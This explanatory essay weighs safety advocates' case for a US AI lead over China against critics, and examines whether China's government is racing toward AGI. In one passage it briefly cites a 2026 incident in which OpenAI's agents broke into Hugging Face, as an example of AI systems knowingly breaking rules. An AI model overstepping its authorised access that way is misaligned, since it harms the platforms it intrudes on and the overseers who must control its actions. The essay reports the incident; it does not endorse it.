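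The government's behaviour has followed diplomacy more closely than rhetoric. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, in July 2026. Trump welcomed Chinese students during trade talks, and the three Michigan biologists went home after their consulate intervened. Throughout this time he and his officials kept saying that America had to beat China at AI. If relations stay calmer after the Shenzhen summit while the race talk continues, the number of new investigations should be better evidence of whether diplomacy or rhetoric matters more.

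## Safety advocates' case for a US lead over China, and its critics

Most hawks want the United States to lead in AI for the sake of power or profit. Some safety advocates also want a US lead because they think a country comfortably ahead could slow down when AI becomes dangerous, whereas one with a rival close behind would press on despite the risk. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, writes that the AI safety community has increasingly split into two camps, one of which he labels "Race to superintelligence safely".

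### Four proposals

The best-known text is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024, after working at OpenAI on how to keep superhuman AI under control. Fortune (2025) reported that people in AI safety circles already knew his writing. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) notes his roots in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most useful ways to do good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence the most powerful weapon people will ever have built and concludes that "the United States must win". He wants AI companies to guard their secrets far better, build their largest computing clusters in the US instead of in dictatorships that offer easy money, and work with the military. He expected China to start racing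 once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and did not claim that it already was.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", an idea that Transformer traces to a draft from the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. This would give the coalition "robust military superiority" as a stick and, as a carrot, a share of AI's benefits to offer any country that backed it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the bargain than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

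In January 2026, Amodei published a 38-page sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. He ranks those who might use AI to seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. He still wants to arm democracies with AI, but "carefully and within limits", because their governments could turn the same tools on their own citizens. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, though he sees some chance of an agreement on biological weapons, since even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks.

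The plainest call for a race comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and is not a safety organisation. Its 2024 report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued against such a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They proposed deterrence instead, in which each power would threaten to disable the other's projects if they came close to superintelligence. Wang's involvement is surprising because, Transformer reports, he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that January to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

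Critics sometimes treat everyone who wants an American lead as a supporter of the commission's crash project. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if its main aim in developing advanced AI is to go faster in order to reach AGI first. Export controls alone don't meet this definition, because someone can support them to slow China down without speeding up at home, or to make a later American pause less risky. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also separates a race to superintelligence from the usual view in Washington, that the US should keep a general technological advantage. Amodei falls somewhere in between. He wants democracies to develop AI quickly as well as restrict chips, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count him among those who favour racing, but he also supports some regulation of American companies.

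### The shared argument

Aschenbrenner's case has four premises:

1. AGI, or the superintelligence that follows it, would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be much worse for the Chinese state to have that advantage than for the United States and its allies to have it.
3. A lead over China would give the US time to make AI safe.
4. The US can win this lead without provoking a war or making China race faster.

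Amodei argues for the entente mostly in terms of power and says little about gaining time for safety work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that superintelligence could bring dominance, so they doubt that anyone could pursue superintelligence peacefully.

### Whether AGI would bring lasting dominance

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. *Situational Awareness* predicts that superintelligent AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even allow the leading country to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before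 they could be used, for example by finding its quietest submarines.

However, unlike Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, China has hundreds. A country that fears losing a city will be careful even with an enemy it could certainly defeat. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countries with submarines and mobile missiles could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. This is uncertain because nobody knows what a superintelligence could invent.

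Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could get far enough ahead to dominate their rivals. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. To keep a large lead, a country would have to stop others from copying its work, which is very hard. On one scale of five security levels, AI companies reach about the second or third, and only the fifth would keep out a well-resourced state that made the theft a top priority. Rivals can also train their own systems on a leading model's answers to paying customers, a technique called distillation.

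The best reply is that a small lead could grow quickly. If AI systems take over AI research, each generation could build a better one in less time, a process many writers call an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could then separate systems about as able as people from systems far beyond them. This is possible, but it also weakens the case for a race. Katzke and Futerman point out that the faster AI improves, the less time its makers have to learn to control it, and if they fail, no country has an advantage.

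Recent history also suggests that a large lead is hard to get. Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of about two years. Seven months after he published, DeepSeek matched OpenAI models that were only a few months old. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, and Aschenbrenner could fairly say that American companies had ignored his advice on security. But whether or not DeepSeek copied OpenAI, the American lead was much shorter than his plan requires.

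### Whether Chinese control would be worse

The Chinese state's record makes the case against it easy, and AI could make that record much worse. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei notes that AI could remove this limit by having machines carry out the repression. Aschenbrenner adds that every past dictatorship was temporary, but a ruler with a perfectly obedient robot army might never fall. Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because it lets people find and correct their mistakes. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and his argument doesn't rely on American values being better.

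A safety advocate, though, has to compare Chinese dominance with losing control of AI altogether. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the US considers the two equally bad. The US is 90 percent confident that it can control a superintelligence, and it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US holds back. The US therefore builds, because building carries a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20 percent chance.

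This result depends heavily on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. Suppose that loss of control counts as 100 units of harm, and that China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control of what it built:

| Harm from Chinese dominance | Expected harm if the US builds | Expected harm if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 11 |
| 25 | 10 | 6.5 |

If Chinese dominance is half as bad as loss of control, racing and holding back are almost equally good choices. If it is a quarter as bad, the US should hold back. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out any harm from American dominance, but it illustrates that people who disagree about racing often disagree about how bad Chinese dominance would be compared with loss of control.

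Safety advocates have argued over this comparison online. One thought that pushing for an arms race would be a mistake even if there were only a 5 percent chance that alignment, the problem of making AI do what its designers intend, is hard. Another explained that a 5 percent risk wouldn't deter many hawks, because they think an AI aligned with the Chinese government's values would be about as bad as a catastrophe. A good objection to the hawks' view is that China's leaders presumably want human beings to exist and mostly live decent lives. A permanent dictatorship would be terrible, but unlike extinction, it would leave people with families, friends and some chance that their rulers would change. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction has to argue for it, and Aschenbrenner mostly describes how the tyranny would work.

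American control has dangers too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system strong enough to defeat any foreign army would also give the few people who ran it power over everyone else in the United States, and would make a coup far easier. Rendall and colleagues also warn of "internal dictators". American courts, elections and newspapers are advantages with no equivalent in China, but they would do least good in a secret government crash programme, which is what the commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests.

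People in the online debate also asked which country's developers would be more likely to keep control of their AI. A commenter who favoured the US listed things China seemed to lack, such as independent testing groups, detailed company safety plans, and employees who resign in protest over safety. Another answered with a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, that counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI and named 11 research groups that wrote many of them. Chinese researchers were evidently thinking about the problem, though they were fewer and less prominent. American companies have also had serious failures. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of AI systems that knowingly break rules. The US may therefore have an advantage in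 keeping control, but probably not one large enough to make a reckless American project safer than a careful Chinese one.

### Whether a lead would buy safety

Aschenbrenner argues that with a two-year lead, the US could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that it could trust its systems and still be well ahead, while a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". If AI development is going to be competitive anyway, this is a good reason to prefer a wide gap to a narrow one.

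However, a country with a lead may never use it to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed an American government that would care about safety, while the Trump administration has pursued dominance and shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be aligned. American companies also compete with each other. A company that is two years ahead of every Chinese rival but one month ahead of another American company has no time to spare, unless the government makes all American companies slow down together. Opponents of such rules often invoke China, so a lead justified on safety grounds can become a reason not to regulate.

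Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a country gains its lead by doubling its speed, its researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they learn less about how to control AI at every stage. Safety tests also lose much of their value, because finding out that a model is dangerous does little good if nobody is willing to stop it. Laws and public debate can't speed up to match, and a race encourages the secrecy that makes debate impossible.

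Supporters of fast development reply that researchers need advanced models to study, and that future models may do much of the safety research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher to do such work. It dissolved the team in 2024 and, according to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, never gave the team the fifth of the company's computing power it had been promised. One company's case doesn't refute the idea, but it illustrates how safety research tends to lose resources under competitive pressure.

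These objections are much stronger against a crash program like the Manhattan Project than against export controls. Racing to gain a year on China would leave American researchers less time at every stage. If the US instead gains the year because Chinese developers lack chips, its researchers lose no time, and they can use the year for safety if their government and companies let them. The safety case for a lead is probably strongest when it relies on export controls.

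In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark rejects the entente strategy entirely, calling it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He and Amodei both take the risks of AI very seriously but disagree about this strategy. Whether a lead is useful depends largely on whether anyone could control a superintelligence soon after building it. If not, a country gains nothing by building it first, and a two-year lead helps only if the country uses the time to stop.

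### Whether the US could win its lead peacefully

Katzke and Futerman argue against a race using its supporters' own assumptions. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, a Chinese government that believed this would have a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States finished building it. If Chinese spies could steal American research, the lead would disappear, and if they couldn't, China would have more reason to use force.

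They see only three ways out of this dilemma, all of them poor. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the US would have no need to race. The US might hide its project, but it would have to conceal enormous data centres, their electricity use and the movements of many researchers. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the US would have no time for safety.

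Aschenbrenner acknowledged this danger, writing that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". His solution was to offer China a deal once it became clear that the US would win. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. But China would have to wait quietly while its position got worse, and nobody could make the US keep its promises once it had a decisive advantage. Amodei's "eternal 1991" is unlikely to reassure Beijing either, because for China's leaders, 1991 is the year a ruling Communist party lost power. Tegmark reports that some people in American and allied circles privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

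War is still far from certain. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose a race, give three reasons for doubt: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over another country's computers. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were losing an AI race regularly ended up fighting, but players in a game have much less to lose than presidents. Export controls have been in force since 2022 without leading to a war. The danger would come mainly at the end of the race, if one side seemed about to pull far ahead.

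The other worry is that an American race would cause a Chinese one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too. How serious this is depends on what China is already doing. They admit that they don't know whether the US should race if the Chinese government were certain to race whatever the US did. The table of expected harms above uses the same assumption, since it keeps the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 20 percent whatever the US does. If American restraint cut that chance to 5 percent, holding back would be better even for someone who thought Chinese dominance as bad as extinction.

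Aschenbrenner replies that no agreement would hold, and calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s partly because each side kept thousands of weapons, so a country that secretly built a few more gained very little. A country that cheated on an AI agreement could gain far more if a lead of a few months could be decisive. Katzke and Futerman answer that a project of this size would be hard to hide, so inspectors could probably detect cheating. They think both countries would prefer to hold back as long as each trusted the other to do so. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, which would leave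 inspectors with much less to look for. An agreement might therefore delay the problem for years without solving it permanently.

These critiques are less independent than their number suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, and Dung also worked on the paper about a moratorium.

### Deterrence instead of a lead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their alternative "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country began a project to build superintelligence, others would first sabotage it secretly, then attack it openly over computer networks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Because every country would expect this, none would start such a project. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three men write that a race between powers willing to risk losing control would be like "global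 Russian roulette".

The plan doesn't require trust in either the Chinese or the American government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count it as racing, because it would slow both sides down, and they think it deserves further study. But they find several weaknesses. Both governments have to believe in the threat already, or one of them may cross the limit by mistake. AI companies may also become so well protected that sabotage no longer works, leaving missile strikes as the only option. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a superintelligence there. And this kind of deterrence can't stop progress in algorithms, because that work isn't tied to a particular site.

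### Safety-linked people and money in Washington

Some critics hold safety advocates partly responsible for the race narrative. The main study is *When the Chips are Down* (2026) by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, which one of them summarised for Transformer. WIRED had traced the 2022 export controls to several people who had overlapped at the White House science office and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford, worked at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and later ran RAND. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

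Public testimony confirms part of this account. In September 2020, Matheny urged Congress to work with allies to restrict exports of chip-making equipment. In March 2021, a month before he joined the National Security Council, Saif Khan of CSET told the Senate that controls would help "ensure that democracies lead in advanced chips". But he also told the senators to look for ways to work with competitors, including China, and avoid a race to the bottom on safety.

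Safety-linked people therefore had real influence on chip policy, and they helped spread the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in Biden's White House. But they did not start the race narrative. Defence contractors and technology companies were using it by 2018, before CSET opened in 2019. Companies also had more obvious reasons to promote it. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget to counter China and won large military contracts, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case. Aschenbrenner may believe everything he wrote, but he now also profits if Americans build what he recommended. After his essay came out, he started a hedge fund that, according to Transformer, manages more than $1.5 billion and mainly invests in energy, chips and data centres.

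CSET's defenders reply, with good evidence, that it spent much of its early effort disputing hawkish claims. In 2019 its researchers estimated that the Chinese government was spending a few billion dollars a year on AI research, far less than the tens of billions that some American officials had suggested and about as much as the US government planned to spend. Helen Toner and Remco Zwetsloot, who had criticised talk of an "AI arms race" in 2018, both later joined CSET. In 2023 Toner and two co-authors argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Americans overestimated Chinese AI and could regulate their own companies without falling behind.

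This reply convincingly answers the charge that CSET exaggerated China's strength, but it is less convincing on the charge that CSET encouraged rivalry. Someone can believe that China is behind and also want to keep it there, and the export controls depended on both views.

Safety advocates who discussed this online disagreed about how hawkish their movement had been. Some remembered arguments about beating China as common before ChatGPT, while others had rarely heard them. One suggested that people became more hawkish after moving to Washington, where it is damaging to say both that AI will be extremely powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China. Another checked the witnesses who testified to the commission that proposed the Manhattan Project and found only one organisation close to effective altruism, CSET. Neither of its two testimonies clearly encouraged a race, though this advocate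 had only skimmed them. This limited evidence does not support the idea that safety advocates were behind the commission's proposal.

### Whether the texts use anti-Chinese tropes

Most of what these safety advocates say about China concerns its government. *Situational Awareness* describes the detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, mass surveillance and Xi Jinping's hold on power, and it blames the Communist Party. Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know the Party's intentions. He applies the same argument to other authoritarian governments and discusses his worries about North Korea in some detail. In this chapter he never proposes vetting AI companies' staff by ancestry. Most of the chapter passes the tests that separate criticism of a state from xenophobia.

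Aschenbrenner says that Chinese models are "often mere ripoffs of American open source releases", which is close to the old image of a nation of imitators. His example is a Chinese model whose design was almost the same as that of Meta's Llama 2. But Meta had released Llama 2 for others to build on, and many Western developers built on it too. Aschenbrenner also says that Chinese engineers are perfectly able to train large models and that China builds power plants much faster than the US, so he isn't claiming that Chinese people can't invent or build things.

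In his worst line, he imagines that the first superintelligences could help design biological weapons to "target specific ethnic groups, e.g. anybody but Han Chinese". He gives no evidence that the Chinese government wants such a weapon, and more than 100 million of China's own citizens are not Han. The line recasts a contest between governments as a war between races, the central fear of the Yellow Peril. This is one example in a long chapter, but it adds nothing to his argument that a few months' lead could be decisive.

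Amodei raises the same possibility in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes of attacks on "people with specific ancestries" without naming any group as attacker or victim. He is also more careful about China in general. He denies any "animus" towards the country and says he ranks the Party first because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He adds that Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI and have no say in what their government does. A disclaimer proves little by itself, and Mark Fisher's in Maryland proved little, but Amodei's reasons would apply to any country with the same three features, and he also lists democracies and his own industry as dangers.

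## Whether China's government is racing to build AGI

People who say that China is racing the United States in AI may mean one of two things. The strong claim is that the Chinese state is trying to build AGI before the United States does, usually because it expects lasting dominance to follow. The weak claim is that China competes with the United States in AI for economic and military power, as it does in shipbuilding or batteries. Critics who call the race narrative inaccurate could be right about the strong claim but wrong about the weak one.

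A government racing to build AGI would name it as the goal, at least in private. It would commit money and computing power to match, direct the work centrally, and accept dangers it would otherwise avoid in order to be first. The Manhattan Project did all of this. In 1942 its physicists started the first nuclear reactor beneath the stands of a Chicago football stadium rather than wait for a delayed site outside the city.

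The best-known case against the strong claim is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and argues that China isn't one of them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes passages in which he writes that people tell the strong version of the story almost only in the West, that many of them profit from it, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He doesn't dismiss superintelligence, and thinks it plausible that AI could one day let a leading country keep its advantage indefinitely.

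The profit motive behind the claim that China is racing to build AGI is a reason to check the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false, since arms companies also lobby about real threats. Most of the talk of a race is American, but Chinese officials rarely argue about strategy in public. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case therefore depends on the evidence about China. In 2025, he and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state project to build it.

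### What Beijing says it wants

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer notes. It aims to put AI to use in factories, schools, hospitals and laboratories, partly to make up for an ageing population. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials who want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. The state's main planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

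Matt Sheehan thinks Chinese leaders value AI as a means to other goals, but he also told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that it is "far and away the technology they care the most about". He says Americans treat every new result as a clue to how close AGI is, whereas China's leaders don't have that endpoint in mind.

Chinese documents on AGI are hard to interpret because the Chinese term for it can also mean "general-purpose AI". Translators at CSET prefer "general-purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles a human mind. In 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, endorsed the development of such AI, which American readers could easily have taken as the start of a race. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an April 2025 debate on China's aims, the Party newspaper *People's Daily* soon explained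 that the term meant systems that can do many tasks instead of one, and that these were at an early stage.

It has become harder to read "general AI" in Chinese policy as meaning only general-purpose models. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says that China will "explore" paths to general AI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian notes that the plan discusses general-purpose models separately, so "general AI" probably means AGI. Transformer interprets the cautious verb "explore" as a lack of commitment. The goal doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary. Qian still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI is near and will change everything.

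Chinese scientists also disagree with Silicon Valley, and with each other, about what AGI would be. Many American developers expect it to come from ever larger language models that learn to improve their own code. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, thinks that true AGI will need a body and must learn by acting in the physical world. So does Song-Chun Zhu, who moved from Los Angeles to Beijing and runs an AGI institute there. Qian suspects that this view is partly a matter of convenience, because China makes robots cheaply and is short of chips. People who hold it have little reason to expect anyone to win a race to AGI suddenly, in a data centre, within a few years.

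### Money and computing power

Much of the critics' evidence predates June 2026, when Reuters reported a national computing plan worth two trillion yuan, or about $295 billion. Eisenman (2026), in *China Policy Monitor No. 1681*, summarises it as a five-year programme to connect computing hubs and data centres across the country. The plan is the best evidence so far for the strong claim that China's government is racing to build AGI. One year of this spending would exceed the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire Manhattan Project.

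American companies are spending far more. The table sets the plan beside two Chinese commitments from 2025, which ChinaTalk describes, and the 2026 budgets of four American companies, which Brookings adds up:

| Spender | Announced amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| National computing plan | $295 billion over five years | $59 billion |
| Bank of China | $140 billion over five years | $28 billion |
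| Alibaba | $52 billion over three years | $17 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion in 2026 | $650 billion |

The three Chinese sums come to about a sixth of the American one. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese commitments may overlap, the Bank of China's money also covers areas such as robotics and new materials, and other Chinese companies have their own budgets. It also doesn't show what Beijing intends, since a poorer competitor could still be racing as hard as it can.

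How Beijing spends the money is better evidence of its intentions. Under the computing plan, at least 80 percent of the hardware must come from domestic suppliers such as Huawei. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of China's main AI conference, cites practitioners who said Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best. Chinese companies still train their leading models mostly on advanced foreign chips, which they use through partners abroad. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China a better chip, the H200, Beijing similarly limited imports to protect its own chip industry.

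Beijing's limits on chip imports are probably the best evidence against the strong claim, because a government that expected the next two or three years to decide who dominates the world would have bought every good chip it could get. But Beijing may be limiting imports because it expects Washington to cut off the supply again and is preparing for a longer contest. The limits are therefore strong evidence against a short race to AGI, but much weaker evidence against one that Beijing expects to last fifteen years.

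The new plan weakens one of the critics' arguments. Transformer wrote in spring 2026 that the government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state AGI project would need. ChinaTalk had estimated that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of the size Americans were building, but found them "smeared like peanut butter on a bagel" across small and often underused sites. A national network is a step towards central control. Its stated purpose is to spread AI through the economy, and training one large model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place. But officials could later reserve much of the network for a single project.

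### Companies that do want AGI

Several Chinese companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI". Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026 shows Liang is still devoted to that goal. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, wants to lead the world in large models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calls AGI his company's ultimate goal and gives a commercial reason. He argues that wages make up about half of the world's output, so AI that could do most human work would create the largest industry of all.

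These companies have also begun to pursue AI that improves itself. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improving AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Qian points out that MiniMax barely connected this with any grand theory. Her warning applies to critics who rely on the absence of "AGI" from official plans, because a company or government can work towards something like AGI without using the term.

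Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese firms believe in AGI more than most observers realise, though he calls himself an outlier. Graylin found that Chinese developers define AGI modestly, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and see it as one long-term goal among several. Both may be right, since a system that could do most human work would also meet the usual American definition.

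The ambitions of DeepSeek or Alibaba don't show what China's government wants, just as OpenAI's don't show what the White House wants. Kyle Chan of Brookings says official policy helps steer most Chinese developers towards goals other than AGI, such as putting AI in physical products. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer chips and less capital than their American rivals.

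Still, the Party has more power over Chinese companies than the US government has over American ones, and it is getting more involved. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Cities and provinces have their own AGI programmes, including one in Wuhan that CSET has studied, though ChinaTalk found that the details of several such programmes concern uses like health care and traffic. Some state-backed laboratories present AGI research as part of AI+ to win support for it. In April 2025, a scientist who thinks about AGI in terms of machines acting in the world briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Xi used the session to call for a nationwide mobilisation for self-reliance in AI, according to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*, but a country can become self-reliant without being first.

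The Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek release strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including their American competitors. This is difficult to reconcile with a state race to build AGI, because officials who expected AGI to bring lasting dominance would be unlikely to want companies to give away progress towards it. Company leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing them. In July, however, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to the most capable models. If the government imposes these limits, this argument will be much weaker.

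### Attitudes to risk

Chinese regulators have been willing to slow companies down. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for permission to release it to the public. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science policy, has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". But the permission Baidu needed was for public release, and the rules are mainly about political content, so they do little to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

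Graylin reports that Chinese developers mostly treat safety as complying with regulations, and that losing control of AI is largely absent from their priorities. This is worrying, but it isn't a sign of racing, because many of these developers apparently don't believe in that danger and so can't be accepting it in order to win.

Beijing's reaction to American warnings is also ambiguous. In September 2026, after Silicon Valley executives called for more caution, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Thorbecke (2026) explains in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. A government racing to build AGI would react this way, but so would any government that was behind, because a general slowdown would preserve the American lead.

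Two months later, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, and some readers took it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The article didn't call for slowing down. Its publication makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders have never heard of superintelligence or think it is science fiction. But a government trying to be the first to cause an intelligence explosion would be unlikely to describe one publicly as a danger to humanity.

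### Why a country might follow without racing

Being second can be a sensible plan because the leader pays for the failed experiments, while a follower can read the published research, hire people who did the work, or train its own models on the outputs of the leader's models. Chorzempa says Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and also hope to build on American work on alignment and security. They may finish a few months later at a fraction of the cost.

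This plan is foolish only if the first country to reach superintelligence could immediately stop everyone else. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, questions whether it could, predicting that Chinese developers would follow closely if Americans succeeded and noting that the United States failed to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Someone who compares AI to electricity has even less reason to hurry, since the countries that gained most from electricity were those that used it widely.

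China may also be following because it lacks the chips to lead. If Washington lifted all its chip restrictions, Beijing might prove more ambitious than it looks. China's chips are scattered and Beijing has limited H200 imports, which suggests that scarcity isn't the whole explanation, but nobody can test this without giving China the chips.

### How far the charge of inaccuracy holds

The claim that China's government is racing to build AGI was inaccurate in 2025 and probably still is, but the evidence against it has weakened. The government now mentions AGI in its main economic plan, is building a national computing network and partly owns one of the companies most committed to AGI. It still hasn't made AGI a priority, put one body in charge of building it or bought the best available chips. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China was not obviously talking or acting,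 at least in public, as though it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They also noted the lack of nuclear-style secrecy. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way.

China could still have a secret AGI project, though a large one would be as hard to hide there as in the United States. A small one would be much easier to hide, but it would not amount to the kind of race that Aschenbrenner or the commission that proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI had in mind.

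Sam Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" looks especially poor in hindsight. The AI "megaproject" that Beijing funded in those years spent only about $300 million, according to ChinaTalk, and divided it among dozens of small research projects.

The charge fails against the weak claim, because Chinese officials and their advisers talk about rivalry much as American hawks do. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, called it the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" in *People's Daily*. The chairman of the Bank of China described large models as a pillar of national security when he announced the bank's trillion yuan in funding. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and the Hoover Institution lists a March 2026 Reuters report that universities with military links had bought servers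 containing restricted AI chips.

China is also competing well. Its open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total Hugging Face downloads, though American companies say some Chinese developers trained on answers from American models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites an Australian count in which China leads in 66 of 74 critical technologies, and says China accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that competition and rivalry are inevitable for now. So critics can't fairly call it false when an American politician says only that the two countries are competing for markets and military strength, even if they dislike the tone.

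Many American statements use evidence for the weaker claim to support conclusions that require the strong one. Alibaba's spending or a Chinese chip factory is evidence of competition. But the conclusion that America must do without safety rules, because whoever reaches AGI first will rule the world, depends on the strong claim, which this evidence doesn't establish. Researchers at CSET agree that China is ahead in putting AI to practical use, but they object to commentators who make the opposite mistake of treating this as a sign that China has lost interest in AGI.

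### How quickly this could change

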